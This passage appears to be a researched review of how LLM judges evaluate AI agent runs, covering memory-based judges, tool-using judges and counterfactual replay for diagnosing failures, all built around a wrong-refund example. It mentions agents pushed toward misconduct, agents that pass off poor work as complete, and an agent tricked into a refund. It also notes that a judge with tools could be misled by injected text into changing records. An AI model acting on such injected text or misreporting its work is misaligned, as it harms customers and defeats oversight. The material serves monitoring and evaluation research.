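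Much of the benefit of memory doesn't depend on having cases that closely match the new one. With a memory built from R-Judge, Gemini's score on ASSEBench's safety records rose from 61.8% to 86.4%, a gain more than four fifths as large as the one it made with cases from ASSEBench itself. Worked examples of how to analyze an agent's run probably help a judge even when they come from another field. A team with few corrections of its own could therefore still benefit, but a large gain wouldn't prove that the judge had learned the team's standards.

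### Few cases, well chosen

Luo and colleagues switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using Gemini on R-Judge:

| Version | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 96.3 |
| Without the extracted features | 94.3 |
| Three random cases instead of similar ones | 85.1 |
| Similar cases without the reasoning | 83.7 |
| No memory | 82.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning but no cases | 81.0 |
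| Without clustering | 78.7 |
| All stored cases at once | 76.3 |

Showing the judge every stored case worked worse than showing it none, so a team can't count on improving its judge by pasting all past corrections into the prompt. Cases without reasoning hardly helped. The extracted features, which take an extra model call for every record, added only two points.

The choice of cases made a large difference. When Luo and colleagues replaced FINCH with k-means and again stored 24 cases, F1 dropped to 88.1%. The length of the embeddings also mattered. The score was 92.2% with vectors of 384 numbers, 96.3% with 512 and 94.1% with 768. They chose 512 by comparing these lengths on R-Judge itself, so the 96.3% is probably somewhat higher than the same design would achieve on fresh data.

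Memory still helped when six of the 24 labels were reversed, with an F1 of 85.4% compared with 82.3% without memory. It took 12 wrong labels to make the memory worse than having no memory. A bad case does more damage when the judge reads it. When Luo and colleagues replaced one of the three retrieved cases with a deliberately misleading one, F1 fell to 84.7%, which removed most of the gain from memory.

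Twenty-four labels is far fewer than the 100 to 200 that Husain and Shankar recommend for each type of failure, but their figure includes labels for testing the judge. Luo and colleagues needed labels on the other 540 records to measure how well AgentAuditor worked. A company that labeled only 24 runs would not know whether to trust the resulting memory.

Memory does not always beat training, either. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 76.7% on R-Judge with AgentAuditor and 83.7% when other researchers instead trained it on 4,000 labeled records. Judging with memory also takes more processor time. The larger QwQ-32B needed 5.8 hours to work through R-Judge with the memory and 2.7 hours without it.

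### The judges in Workerville

A more recent version of this design judges longer runs and uses reasons written by people. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) studies how agents behave in a simulated workplace where a supervisor, coworkers and stored memories can push them toward misconduct. Three judges review each five-step run. One looks for disclosure of protected information, another for harmful actions such as unauthorized payments, and the third for poor work that the agent passes off as complete.

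Each judge has its own memory, with 241, 238 and 477 cases respectively. The researchers selected the cases by clustering, as in AgentAuditor. Three experts then read each complete run, labeled it independently, settled their disagreements and recorded the evidence and the reason for the verdict. For a new run, the judge receives the three cases whose embeddings are most similar to the run's, without a second ranking by features.

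The researchers tested each judge on 200 runs that a separate group of experts had labeled, half safe and half unsafe. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview as the underlying model, the judges were 98.0%, 97.5% and 95.0% accurate. The judge of poor work was the least accurate, and its scores imply nine or ten false alarms among the 100 safe runs and at most one missed failure. If only one run in a hundred were bad, false alarms at that rate would outnumber real findings by about nine to one.

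The test was in some ways easier than judging an unfamiliar agent. Workerville has only 210 tasks, which six models performed under 16 workplace conditions. The researchers kept the test runs out of the memory but don't mention excluding other runs of the same tasks, so a judge may have had a labeled example of the task it was grading. Having such an example is realistic for routine refunds, since a shop's agent handles many nearly identical requests, but not for a request that nobody has made before.

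The judges also had criteria that people had written for each task, specifying in advance which information was protected, which actions counted as harmful and what the agent was supposed to deliver. For the refund run, the equivalent would be telling the judge beforehand that the kettle order was the right one. Workerville's memory therefore adds to a hand-written evaluation suite rather than replacing it.

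Luo and colleagues report no run of the judges without the retrieved cases, so it is unknown how much the memory adds. Two other underlying models with the same memory were between 92.0% and 96.0% accurate. The criteria are so detailed that all three models might have done nearly as well without the memory.

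## Judges that write their own memory

MemAlign, AgentAuditor and the Workerville judges all learn from verdicts that people supply. A judge that has to improve without people can learn only from its own verdicts. In the memory loop, this means dropping the human feedback h_t from the update:

```
M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, ŷ_t)
```

If the judge passes the kettle run, this formula includes nothing that could show the verdict is wrong, and the judge may add the run to its memory as an example of a well-handled refund.

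### Learning While Evaluating

Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, built a judge of this kind and called the method Learning While Evaluating (LWE). The judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Its memory, M, is a "meta-prompt", a set of general instructions for writing grading instructions. The judge works through the cases in order:

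```
P_t = BuildEvalPrompt(M, x_t)       write criteria and steps for this case
y_t = Judge(P_t, x_t)               pick the better answer
f_t = Feedback(M, P_t, x_t, y_t)    criticize the verdict
M   = RefineMetaPrompt(M, F)        after every four cases, revise M
```

F is the feedback from the last four cases. In the feedback step, the model rates its own verdict from 1 to 5, states whether it is confident, and writes a few tips for future grading instructions. The same model does every step and is never given the correct answer. When the meta-prompt exceeds 10,000 characters, the model condenses it to about half its length.

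One revision told the judge to penalize exaggerations as well as omissions, and to weigh how much each error mattered. Such advice can change a verdict. In one case, two descriptions of a photo of friends on a couch were almost identical, except that one mentioned snacks on the table. A judge with a fixed prompt preferred the one with snacks for its extra detail. A judge using LWE chose the other. That was the correct choice, presumably because the photo showed no snacks.

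### Revising only after a contradiction

Running all four steps on every case takes 10.9 times as much text as a fixed prompt. Selective LWE avoids most of that extra text. The judge first compares each pair twice with a fixed prompt, reversing the order of the answers the second time. It keeps the verdict if it picks the same answer both times, and runs the full procedure only on the cases where it switches. LLM judges often favor an answer because of its position, so a switch suggests that the judge is unsure.

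Jwa and colleagues tested both versions on VL-RewardBench (1,247 cases) and on 1,000 cases from Multimodal RewardBench. Each case has an image, a question, two written answers and a label showing which answer is better. The table gives results for GPT-4.1. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when the judge sees each pair in one random order. Consistency is the share of pairs where the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right in both.

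| Method | VL: accuracy | VL: consistency | VL: pair accuracy | Multimodal: accuracy | Multimodal: consistency | Multimodal: pair accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 62.9% | 80.1% | 52.9% | 80.8% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 1.0× |
| New prompt for each case, no memory | 66.1% | 72.7% | 52.9% | 81.5% | 86.5% | 74.2% | 2.5× |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 69.8% | 86.8% | 62.9% | 81.1% | 90.1% | 76.4% | 12.9× |
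| LWE | 74.5% | 80.5% | 64.6% | 79.9% | 84.6% | 72.7% | 10.9× |
| Selective LWE | 67.6% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 83.6% | 94.7% | 80.8% | 3.9× |
| TextGrad (uses labels) | 73.0% | 74.9% | 61.5% | 82.1% | 83.6% | 74.1% | 4.4× |

Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, retrieves similar past cases and updates a memory after each new case. TextGrad rewrites the judge's prompt using a few labeled cases and then keeps that prompt fixed.

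Selective LWE was more accurate than the fixed prompt by 4.7 points on the first benchmark and 2.8 on the second. About half of its cost comes from the two initial readings of each pair.

The judge in the table's second row also writes new criteria for each case but never revises its meta-prompt, so comparing it with full LWE helps show what the memory added. Full LWE was 8.4 points more accurate on VL-RewardBench but 1.6 points less accurate on Multimodal RewardBench, where it also scored slightly below the fixed prompt. Full LWE's accuracy also varied somewhat with the order of the cases, ranging from 71.3% to 77.6% over three random orders of VL-RewardBench, while Selective LWE's stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%.

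The gains varied even more between models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Selective LWE added only 1.4 and 0.7 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 70.3% and from 54.0% to 82.3%, but the method cost 15.2 times as much as the fixed prompt because the model contradicted itself on more than half of the cases. The fixed prompt's accuracy was close to chance, possibly because the model gave verdicts in a format that the software couldn't read. If so, the gain overstates how much the model's judgment improved. Qwen3-VL, a large open model, often failed to write usable grading instructions.

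A judge of agent traces would need a different test for contradictions, since a single trace has no second answer to swap places with. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages. A refund judge could grade the same trace twice, with its list of error types in a different order each time. Both tests would require reading every trace at least twice, which is expensive when a trace runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

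### More consistent without being more accurate

When a judge compares two answers in both orders, it can be right both times (a share p of the cases), wrong both times (q), or split (r). Then:

```
consistency   = p + q
pair accuracy = p
accuracy      ≈ p + r/2
```

A judge becomes more consistent when it settles on one verdict in cases where its verdicts were split. If it settles half of these cases correctly, its consistency and pair accuracy both rise, even though it has learned nothing and its accuracy is unchanged.

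A judge with a fixed prompt would be perfectly consistent if it always read the two answers in alphabetical order, whatever order they arrived in. Its pair accuracy would then equal its ordinary accuracy, about 62.9% on the first benchmark and 80.8% on the second. Selective LWE reached 64.8% and 80.8%. Jwa and colleagues treat pair accuracy as the more reliable measure, but their method beats sorting the answers, which takes almost no computation, by only about 1.9 points on the first benchmark and ties it on the second.

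Ordinary accuracy is a better test because the labels come from outside the judge. It also improved, but by much less than consistency, which rose 13.9 points on VL-RewardBench. The accuracy gain came entirely from the split cases. In one run, the judge got 189 of the 248 split cases right on VL-RewardBench, up from 125, and 92 of the 137 on Multimodal RewardBench, up from 62. Nobody gave the judge new information, so the better instructions probably helped it use knowledge it already had but hadn't used in its first verdicts.

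Selective LWE never revisits pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders. There were 340 of these on VL-RewardBench and 117 on Multimodal RewardBench, so the method's accuracy could not have exceeded 72.7% and 88.3%, respectively, even if it had correctly settled every pair that the judge got right in only one order. It settled some of those pairs on the wrong answer, which raised the share that the judge got wrong in both orders from 27.2% to 29.2% on VL-RewardBench and from 11.6% to 13.9% on Multimodal RewardBench.

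The kettle run could easily be such a case. Every step appears to succeed, so a judge might pass the run every time, and a method that acts only on contradictions would leave that verdict unchanged.

Revising the consistent verdicts as well does not reliably help. When Jwa and colleagues ran full LWE on those cases, the number of correct verdicts rose from 659 to 733 out of 999 on VL-RewardBench but fell from 746 to 730 out of 863 on Multimodal RewardBench. Before revision, about a third of the consistent verdicts were wrong on the first benchmark and about one in seven on the second. A team without labels can't know how often its own judge's consistent verdicts are wrong, so it can't tell whether revision would help.

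TextGrad shows that a judge can become more accurate but less consistent. With 20 labeled cases from VL-RewardBench, it raised the judge's accuracy by 10.1 points and lowered its consistency by 5.2 points. A team that measured only consistency would have rejected the more accurate judge. Labeled cases did not always help this much. With 40 from Multimodal RewardBench, TextGrad raised accuracy by only 1.3 points.

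Overall accuracy can hide a systematic error. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied models trained on a judge's verdicts. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. The model's accuracy and overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem. The experiment did not involve memory, but a memory might spread errors similarly if a judge turned a few bad verdicts into a general rule.

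Yue and Vance also found evidence for self-agreement in the same work. They rewarded a model for giving the answer that had been most common among its samples before training. The model earned as much reward as it did when trained with the answer key, and it kept answering questions about former capitals. Self-agreement can be a useful guide when a model's most common answer is usually right, but checking whether it is right still requires some labeled cases.

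### Stores of past failures

A judge can also keep records of particular mistakes. A survey by You et al. divides the memory of agentic judges into notes made during a run, evidence from the current case that the judge may reopen, and experience from earlier evaluations. Most of the surveyed judges keep only notes within a run, and the survey gives just two examples that reuse experience across cases, Table-Critic and FACT-AUDIT.

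Table-Critic looks for mistakes in a model's reasoning about tables. It keeps a tree of error types with templates for criticizing each one, and adds to the tree after a criticism leads to a successful correction. For the refund agent, one branch might cover mixed-up records, with a template for comparing the item in the complaint with the item in the order.

FACT-AUDIT uses past failures to choose what to test next. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-AUDIT*, wanted to find out which claims a given language model is bad at checking. Their system starts with a list of claim types, such as manipulated news or claims that take several steps of reasoning, and writes ten test cases for each. The tested model decides whether each claim is true and justifies its answer. A judge then compares the response with a reference answer, scores it from 1 to 10 and writes a comment. Each record in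 the memory contains four things:

```
{x, r, s, c} = {test case, response, score, comment}
```

An agent called the Prober reads earlier records and writes a new case that it expects the model to fail. The judge grades the response and adds it to the memory, and the cycle repeats for up to 30 rounds. Once every claim type has been covered, another agent reads the low-scoring cases and proposes new types to test. GPT-4o plays all these roles. Auditing one model takes about six hours and costs about $25.

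In one record, GPT-4o correctly accepted the claim that bamboo can grow 35 inches in a day, but its justification equated 35 inches with 91 centimeters instead of 88.9. A test that checked only the verdict would have missed this mistake. The stored comment gives the Prober a reason to try more cases with unit conversions.

Lin and colleagues audited 13 models. The share of responses that scored 3 or less ranged from 12.0% for GPT-4o to 57.3% for a version of Llama 2. GPT-4o's first place may reflect bias, because GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers and graded the responses.

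Three professional fact-checkers reviewed a sample of 600 cases to check the judge. They accepted 89.0% of its scores and comments and 90.3% of the reference answers. These are good results for a system without human feedback, but they suggest that around one record in ten contains a bad grade. The Prober can't identify those records, so it may spend rounds investigating a weakness that the model doesn't have.

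It is also unclear how much the memory helped, because Lin and colleagues did not compare the Prober with a version that had no access to earlier results. As the Prober wrote more cases, the failure rate fell and then leveled off. If past failures had been leading it to weak spots, the rate might have risen instead. Lin and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that a larger test covers the model more fully.

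The memory in FACT-AUDIT describes the model under test and does not correct the judge's standards. For the refund agent, a similar memory could lead to more tests with customers who have several open orders. But the resulting failure rate would not measure how often real customers receive the wrong refund, because the system looks for difficult cases.

### A memory of earlier verdicts

Arize cites an experiment from *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) as a reason for caution. The judge in that experiment checked software that coding agents wrote for 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Many requirements depended on others. For example, a program has to load its data before it can train a model on them. Three experts reviewed the same work and debated their differences until they agreed, which gave the researchers an independent standard to compare the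 judge against.

Zhuge and colleagues added the judge's components one at a time and measured how often its verdicts on one coding agent, OpenHands, matched those of the experts. A bare model judging whether each requirement was met agreed with the experts 65.03% of the time. Adding components that mapped the project's files, read them and located the relevant ones raised agreement to 90.44%. Later in the sequence, adding a memory of the judge's earlier verdicts lowered agreement from 88.52% to 87.97%.

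That drop is about two requirements out of 365, too few to show that memory does harm. But memory brought no benefit in this test, and the researchers left it out of the final design. They suspected that one wrong verdict could cause a chain of others. A judge that had passed one requirement may also have been too willing to pass the next. Similarly, a refund judge that had recorded "correct order selected" at step 4 might rely on that note when it reached the payment at step 7.

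The memory was meant to help with connected requirements within a task, so the result is weak evidence about whether lessons from one project would help a judge with a different one. Carrying lessons between projects is closer to what a judge of deployed agents needs.

### Learning from unlabeled logs

Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* reports a more encouraging result, though for an agent that answers questions about business data rather than for a judge. Engineers gave the agent logs of past user conversations without correct answers. An LLM judge picked out the helpful conversations, and MemAlign stored them. The agent's score on test questions rose from 2.5% to over 50%. After only 62 logs, it had passed the 33.0% it scored with expert-written instructions. It also needed about 4 reasoning steps per question instead of 19.

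The judge in this experiment only filtered the logs. Databricks did not measure whether the judge's verdicts were right or try the same logs without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

The agent also had help from the database and from people in learning which tables to use and what users preferred. A judge working alone would lack that help. If the agent remembers a table that no longer exists, its next query will fail. A wrong verdict on a refund produces no error message, so it can stay in the judge's memory until a customer complains or somebody reads the trace.

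## What a judge can verify, and what needs a re-run

A judge is less likely to store a wrong verdict if it can check the verdict first. The evidence it needs depends on the claim. A report on the refund run might include these four:

| Claim | Evidence needed | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No tool call hit a rate limit | The trace | Code reads the status codes |
| The agent refunded the lamp, but the customer complained about the kettle | The trace, including messages | A model compares the complaint with the order |
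| The money reached the customer | The payment system's records | A tool queries the records |
| Picking the lamp order at step 4 caused the wrong refund | Another run | The agent runs again with the kettle order at step 4 |

### Checks that code can make

Plain code is well suited to checking claims with an exact answer, such as whether a tool call is valid JSON. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) adds three checks. One uses the tool results the agent received to recompute a total it stated. Another checks whether the agent made every call the task required. The last compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return, so it can flag a bad result as soon as it arrives. In one test, the three checks together caught 96% of failures, compared with 60% without the check for required calls. Neither setup flagged a correct run.

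The rise from 60% to 96% depends on knowing which calls each task requires, and listing those calls is part of writing an evaluation suite. The kettle run would still pass all three checks, because the agent made every expected call, each tool returned a normal result, and the refund matched the price of the lamp.

### Looking outside the trace

An agent's own account of its work can mislead a judge, so it helps if the judge can check outside records. You et al. examined the tools of 34 agentic judges and found that most ran code or searched for information, while a few operated a computer interface to see what an agent had done.

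Judges also differ in when they use their tools. Some follow a fixed rule, such as querying the payment system after every refund. Others check only when the evidence they already have seems weak, which takes fewer tool calls but can miss failures that don't show in the trace. For example, if the payment tool reported success and the bank rejected the transfer an hour later, the trace would look complete and the judge would have no reason to check. More flexible judges choose each check based on what they have just found, or run new tests.

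Unlike traces, outside records keep changing. Suppose a support worker reverses the lamp refund the next morning. A judge that queries the customer's balance that afternoon will find nothing wrong. It would need the dated transaction history to see what the agent did.

A judge with tools may also read a web page or customer message containing text that it mistakes for an instruction. If it has broad permissions, it could then change the records it was supposed to inspect. You et al. recommend limiting what judges can do with their tools. For example, a judge that checks refunds needs to read payment records but not issue payments.

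It is still unclear how much tools improve verdicts. You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three ordinary judges trained to reason before answering. Overall scores, in percent, were:

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agentic | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
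| VerifiAgent | Agentic | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agentic | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | Ordinary | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | Ordinary | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | Ordinary | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

The agentic judges were not consistently better than the ordinary ones. TIR-Judge, which can run code, led on two benchmarks, but the other four agentic judges scored below all three ordinary judges on RM-Bench. Running code did not always help, even in mathematics. TIR-Judge scored 91.9% on RM-Bench's math questions, compared with 83.9% for the best ordinary judge, but on JudgeBench's math questions it scored 71.8%, compared with 83.2%.

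These results are weak evidence about judges of deployed agents. The judges use different underlying models, so the scores do not isolate the effect of tools. All three benchmarks also give the judge a fixed pair of answers and no payment system or database to query, so they barely test whether it can find missing evidence.

### Causes and coincidences

A root cause is the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. Even a complete record of a run shows only what happened, so a judge that names a root cause is making a claim about how the run would have ended if that step had been corrected.

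Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that labeling a finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. Suppose a judge reads 40 transcripts in which the agent refunded the wrong item, and finds that in 36 of them the agent never asked the customer to confirm the item. The missing question may not be the cause, because the agent may skip it just as often when it refunds the right item. Even if the agent skips it more often in failed runs, long conversations might cause both the skipped questions and the mixed-up orders.

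Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into a similar problem in a set of attacks on AI agents. Of the attacks that led to unsafe actions, 84.9% had reached the agent through a response from an outside service, but 84.6% of all the tasks they had labeled delivered the attack that way. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the benchmark's creators built the benchmark, and isn't evidence that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behavior, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for other routes, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference in either direction.

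An error may also be harmless. *VERSE* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted single faults into 297 successful traces and replayed them, for a total of 3,868 replays. Only 35.7% of the replays failed. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits led to failure about half the time, while faults in the agent's context did so in 6.7% of cases. With two faults at once, 81.0% of runs failed. An obvious mistake that a judge finds in a failed run is therefore only a possible cause, since the run might have failed without it.

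Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers who blame something in an agent's history for a failure to test the claim. The researchers would restore the agent to an earlier point, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue. The standard also allows a method that takes fewer resources if researchers have validated it on a representative set of failures whose causes such tests have confirmed. A judge that only reads transcripts could qualify if someone had measured its errors this way.

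According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), past diagnoses can make a cause plausible, and a controlled re-run can test it. A judge that remembers ten mixed-up orders still has to check whether an eleventh order was mixed up, even though it has good reason to suspect so.

### DoVer: changing an instruction

*DoVer* tests diagnoses of runs by several cooperating agents, where an "orchestrator" makes the plan and gives the others instructions. Its procedure has four steps:

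1. A model splits the log into attempts. Each attempt begins when the orchestrator makes a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspected agent and step and explains what went wrong.
3. The model turns this diagnosis into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction it gave another agent.
4. The system restores the run to the suspected step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times because the outcome can vary.

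A diagnosis is validated if at least two of the three re-runs succeed. Otherwise, the system checks whether the agents followed the edit and how many milestones from a human-written solution they reached. If they followed the edit in at least two runs and made more than 20% extra progress, the diagnosis is partly validated. If they followed it without making that much progress, the diagnosis is refuted. The remaining cases are inconclusive.

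| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful re-runs | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On a set of math problems with a different agent framework, 49.0% of re-runs succeeded. The agents ran on GPT-4o, so agents on newer models might follow the edits more reliably.

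One refuted diagnosis, for a question about a train timetable, was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The edit told the agent to open the file, which it had already done. The agent followed the instruction, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. The researchers later added a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved PDF handling, and DoVer could then repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

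Failed re-runs are still useful in this way, but "refuted" is too strong for some of them. The model may have found the right step but written a poor correction, or a later mistake may have caused the repaired run to fail. A successful re-run is also ambiguous, because the edit may have given the agent a hint that had little to do with the original mistake. A model also decides whether the agents followed each edit, so part of the verification still depends on an LLM judge.

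### REFLECT: using the re-run to revise the diagnosis

DoVer tests a diagnosis and reports the result. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the result to reconsider where the error was. It focuses on silent failures like the lamp refund, in which nothing in the run signals a problem.

A model first picks a suspicious step and writes a correction specific to its diagnosis. REFLECT inserts the correction into the recorded conversation and reruns the agent from there. If the outcome changes, the model compares the two runs to make its final choice of the faulty step. For the refund run, the model might first suspect the payment at step 7. If a correction there led the agent to reopen the order list, that would point back to the selection at step 4.

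On all four benchmarks in the study, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model. Its advantage was largest on traces with structured tool calls, which resemble a refund agent's work more than free-form reasoning does. It can also suggest where an error occurred when no correct answer is available, as is usual with a deployed agent.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the study does not report how faithfully the replays reproduced the original conditions. They also note that it ran the corrected agent at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness, but ran the controls (an irrelevant correction and a correction at the wrong step) at 0.2, so some of the difference in results could come from the temperature.

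### Causal Agent Replay: drawing a decision again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) starts with an agent that an attacker tricked into issuing a refund. One step decides on the refund and the next issues it. Blaming the step that issues the refund would miss the decision, much as blaming step 7 would in the kettle run.

The method repeatedly returns to a step, lets the same model choose again without any correction, and continues the run. If the outcome often changes, it was sensitive to that choice. The method can also replace an agent's action, a tool's result, the earlier conversation or the underlying model.

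Suppose the refund agent correctly picks the kettle order 60% of the time when step 4 is redrawn. Redrawing step 4 then prevents about 60% of wrong refunds. But redrawing step 2, where the agent confirms the customer's identity, has the same effect, because it also redraws every later decision. Shah's rule avoids blaming step 2 by picking the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect. If the agent always refunds the lamp once it has chosen the lamp order, the rule correctly picks step 4.

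The rule finds the last step where the run could still be saved, which may come after the root cause. If the agent sometimes notices the mix-up just before paying, the rule could select step 7 instead of step 4. The method can also miss a systematic mistake. An agent that always picks the most recent order will pick the lamp every time step 4 is re-run, so that step will seem to have no effect. Finding that mistake requires forcing the agent to select the kettle order.

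Some failures need two mistakes. The agent might pick the wrong order and then also skip a check that would have caught it. Correcting either mistake saves the run, so a method that tests one step at a time can give both of them full responsibility. Shah divides the responsibility with Shapley values, a method from game theory:

```
φ_i  = average over all orderings of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
v(S) = P(bad outcome | steps in S keep their recorded actions,
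                       all other steps are redrawn)
```

S is the set of steps before step i in a given ordering. The formula measures how much more likely the bad outcome becomes when step i is also fixed at its recorded action, and averages this over all orderings. The number of orderings grows very quickly with the number of steps, so the software samples some of them.

Shah tested this on an artificial three-step process in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those two steps responsibility scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and the other step a score close to zero. The three scores added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. In another artificial process, the rule for single steps found the decisive step.

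These tests show that the calculations work when the cause is known and the process is simple. Shah did not test whether the method finds the causes of real failures.

### Comparing with an unchanged re-run

An agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck, so a test of a correction needs a control run in which the agent repeats its original action from the same point and then continues.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built such a control into a test with a simulated online shop. Agents there handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A judge reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. Its score is:

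```
causal repair = success rate with the replacement action
                − success rate with the original action
```

Each success rate comes from five continuations. The software removes free text from the replacement action so that the judge cannot give the agent a hint. It also re-runs the earlier steps and confirms that every tool result is identical before applying the change.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 current models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but its lead over the other models was not statistically reliable. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so choosing the right step mattered.

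Luck played little part in these results, because the researchers had kept only failures that persisted when the agent tried again. It can matter more in other studies. *MASIF* (2026) compared repaired replays with unchanged ones for seven agent setups, and the repaired replays rescued substantially more failed runs in only four. DoVer's main results do not include an unchanged re-run from the same step, so some of its successes may be due to luck.

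A high repair score does not prove that a judge found the root cause. In the refund run, either choosing the kettle order at step 4 or reopening it at step 6 could fix the outcome.

A judge that explains failures well is also not necessarily good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best judges of finished runs but the weakest of five models at watching a run and stepping in before an irreversible action.

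### Whether the restored run matches the original

All these tests assume that the restored agent starts in the same situation as before. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this assumption with 24 saved states from an environment for testing agents. They replaced the model with a fixed script so that the model could not cause any differences, and made tool calls fail at random at a rate of 5% or 20%.

In all 24 states, the five restored copies behaved identically to one another, which seems to confirm that the snapshots worked. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher rate.

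Software usually takes its random numbers from a fixed sequence, and the snapshots did not record the original run's position in it. The copies all started from the same wrong position, so they matched each other, but different tool calls failed than in the original. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the original. Re-executing the recorded steps from the beginning also worked.

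For the refund agent, such a mismatch might be an order search that timed out in the original run but succeeded in the replay. The agent might then pick the right order because the search worked, and an engineer could wrongly credit the correction. Comparing several copies with each other would not reveal the problem, so at least one copy has to be compared with the original run or a separate reconstruction of it.

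The study does not show how often this leads to a wrong diagnosis. The script retried failed calls until they worked, so the final results were the same in every case. An agent that gives up or changes its plan after a failed call could be affected more.

Exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched, though four pairs is a very small sample. All 34 calls matched on a system they controlled. A team using a hosted model can avoid relying on exact replay by running the changed and unchanged versions many times each and comparing their success rates.

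### When a deployed agent cannot be replayed

Each replay of the refund run could pay the customer again or send another email. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason, and the shop would need a test copy of its order and payment systems to replay the run safely.

Recorded tool results can replace real tool calls only while the agent makes the same calls as in the original run. If the agent selects the kettle order at step 4 of the replay, it next checks whether the kettle qualifies for a refund, but the recording has only the answer for the lamp. The missing answer has to come from a copy of the database or be made up by a model.

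The same is true of the customer. If the corrected agent asks which item arrived cracked, the real customer is no longer there to reply. A model could play her part, but its answers might be clearer or more patient than hers.

Many systems don't save enough to restart a run. *DoVer* could not use the published Who&When logs because they contained only the agents' messages, so it had to collect new failures with saved states. Making two agent frameworks able to restart from saved states took considerable engineering work. This would be harder still for agents that act at the same time or run on a platform whose internals the team can't access. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that current testing tools offer little support for controlling or replaying the random parts of a run.

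A team can sometimes test a smaller claim instead. *Sports Agent* (2026), a system that answers questions about sports data, investigates its errors by changing a database query and comparing the results, without altering any data. Even a successful comparison gives only local support for the suspected cause, because the change may have affected more than one thing. In the refund example, an engineer could test whether a different search would have put the kettle order first, but that would not show whether the agent would have chosen that order.

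Another fallback is to have a model predict what would have happened. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step and runs the rest of the task where it can, and predicts the result where it can't. A prediction takes less compute than a re-run and does no harm, but it is again an untested opinion.

Replaying everything would also take too many runs. Testing all 12 steps of the refund run with five changed and five unchanged continuations each would take 120 partial runs. If a judge first narrows the search to one step, ten are enough. A sensible team would therefore let the judge propose causes and save replay for failures that are serious or common.

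### Testing suggested fixes

A correction that rescues one run may not be a good permanent fix. Telling the agent to choose the kettle order would help only one customer. A general instruction to match the refunded item to the complaint would affect every refund, so the team has to test whether it helps on failed runs and does damage on successful ones.

*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM went from diagnoses to tested fixes for CUGA, an agent system for businesses. The software has 15 tools that check the instructions, inputs and outputs of each model call. A few use plain code, for instance to find invalid Python or a name that changed between input and output. The others are LLM judges, which explain each problem and recommend three corrections. Two further tools look for root causes, one in the model's outputs and the other in the findings of the checks.

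AgentFixer assigns severity to the findings of its checks by type:

| Severity | Types of problem |
|---|---|
| Critical | Syntax errors, missing or wrong data fields |
| Moderate | Actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, wrong formats, altered information |
| Minor | Ignored instructions, gaps in the prompt's examples, odd or repeated characters |

These levels reflect how likely a problem is to stop the software, not how much it harms a customer, so the lamp refund could count as minor if a judge classed it as an ignored instruction. The checks are also very sensitive, with detection rates of 64% to 88%, and Mulian and colleagues acknowledge that many of the problems do not make a run fail.

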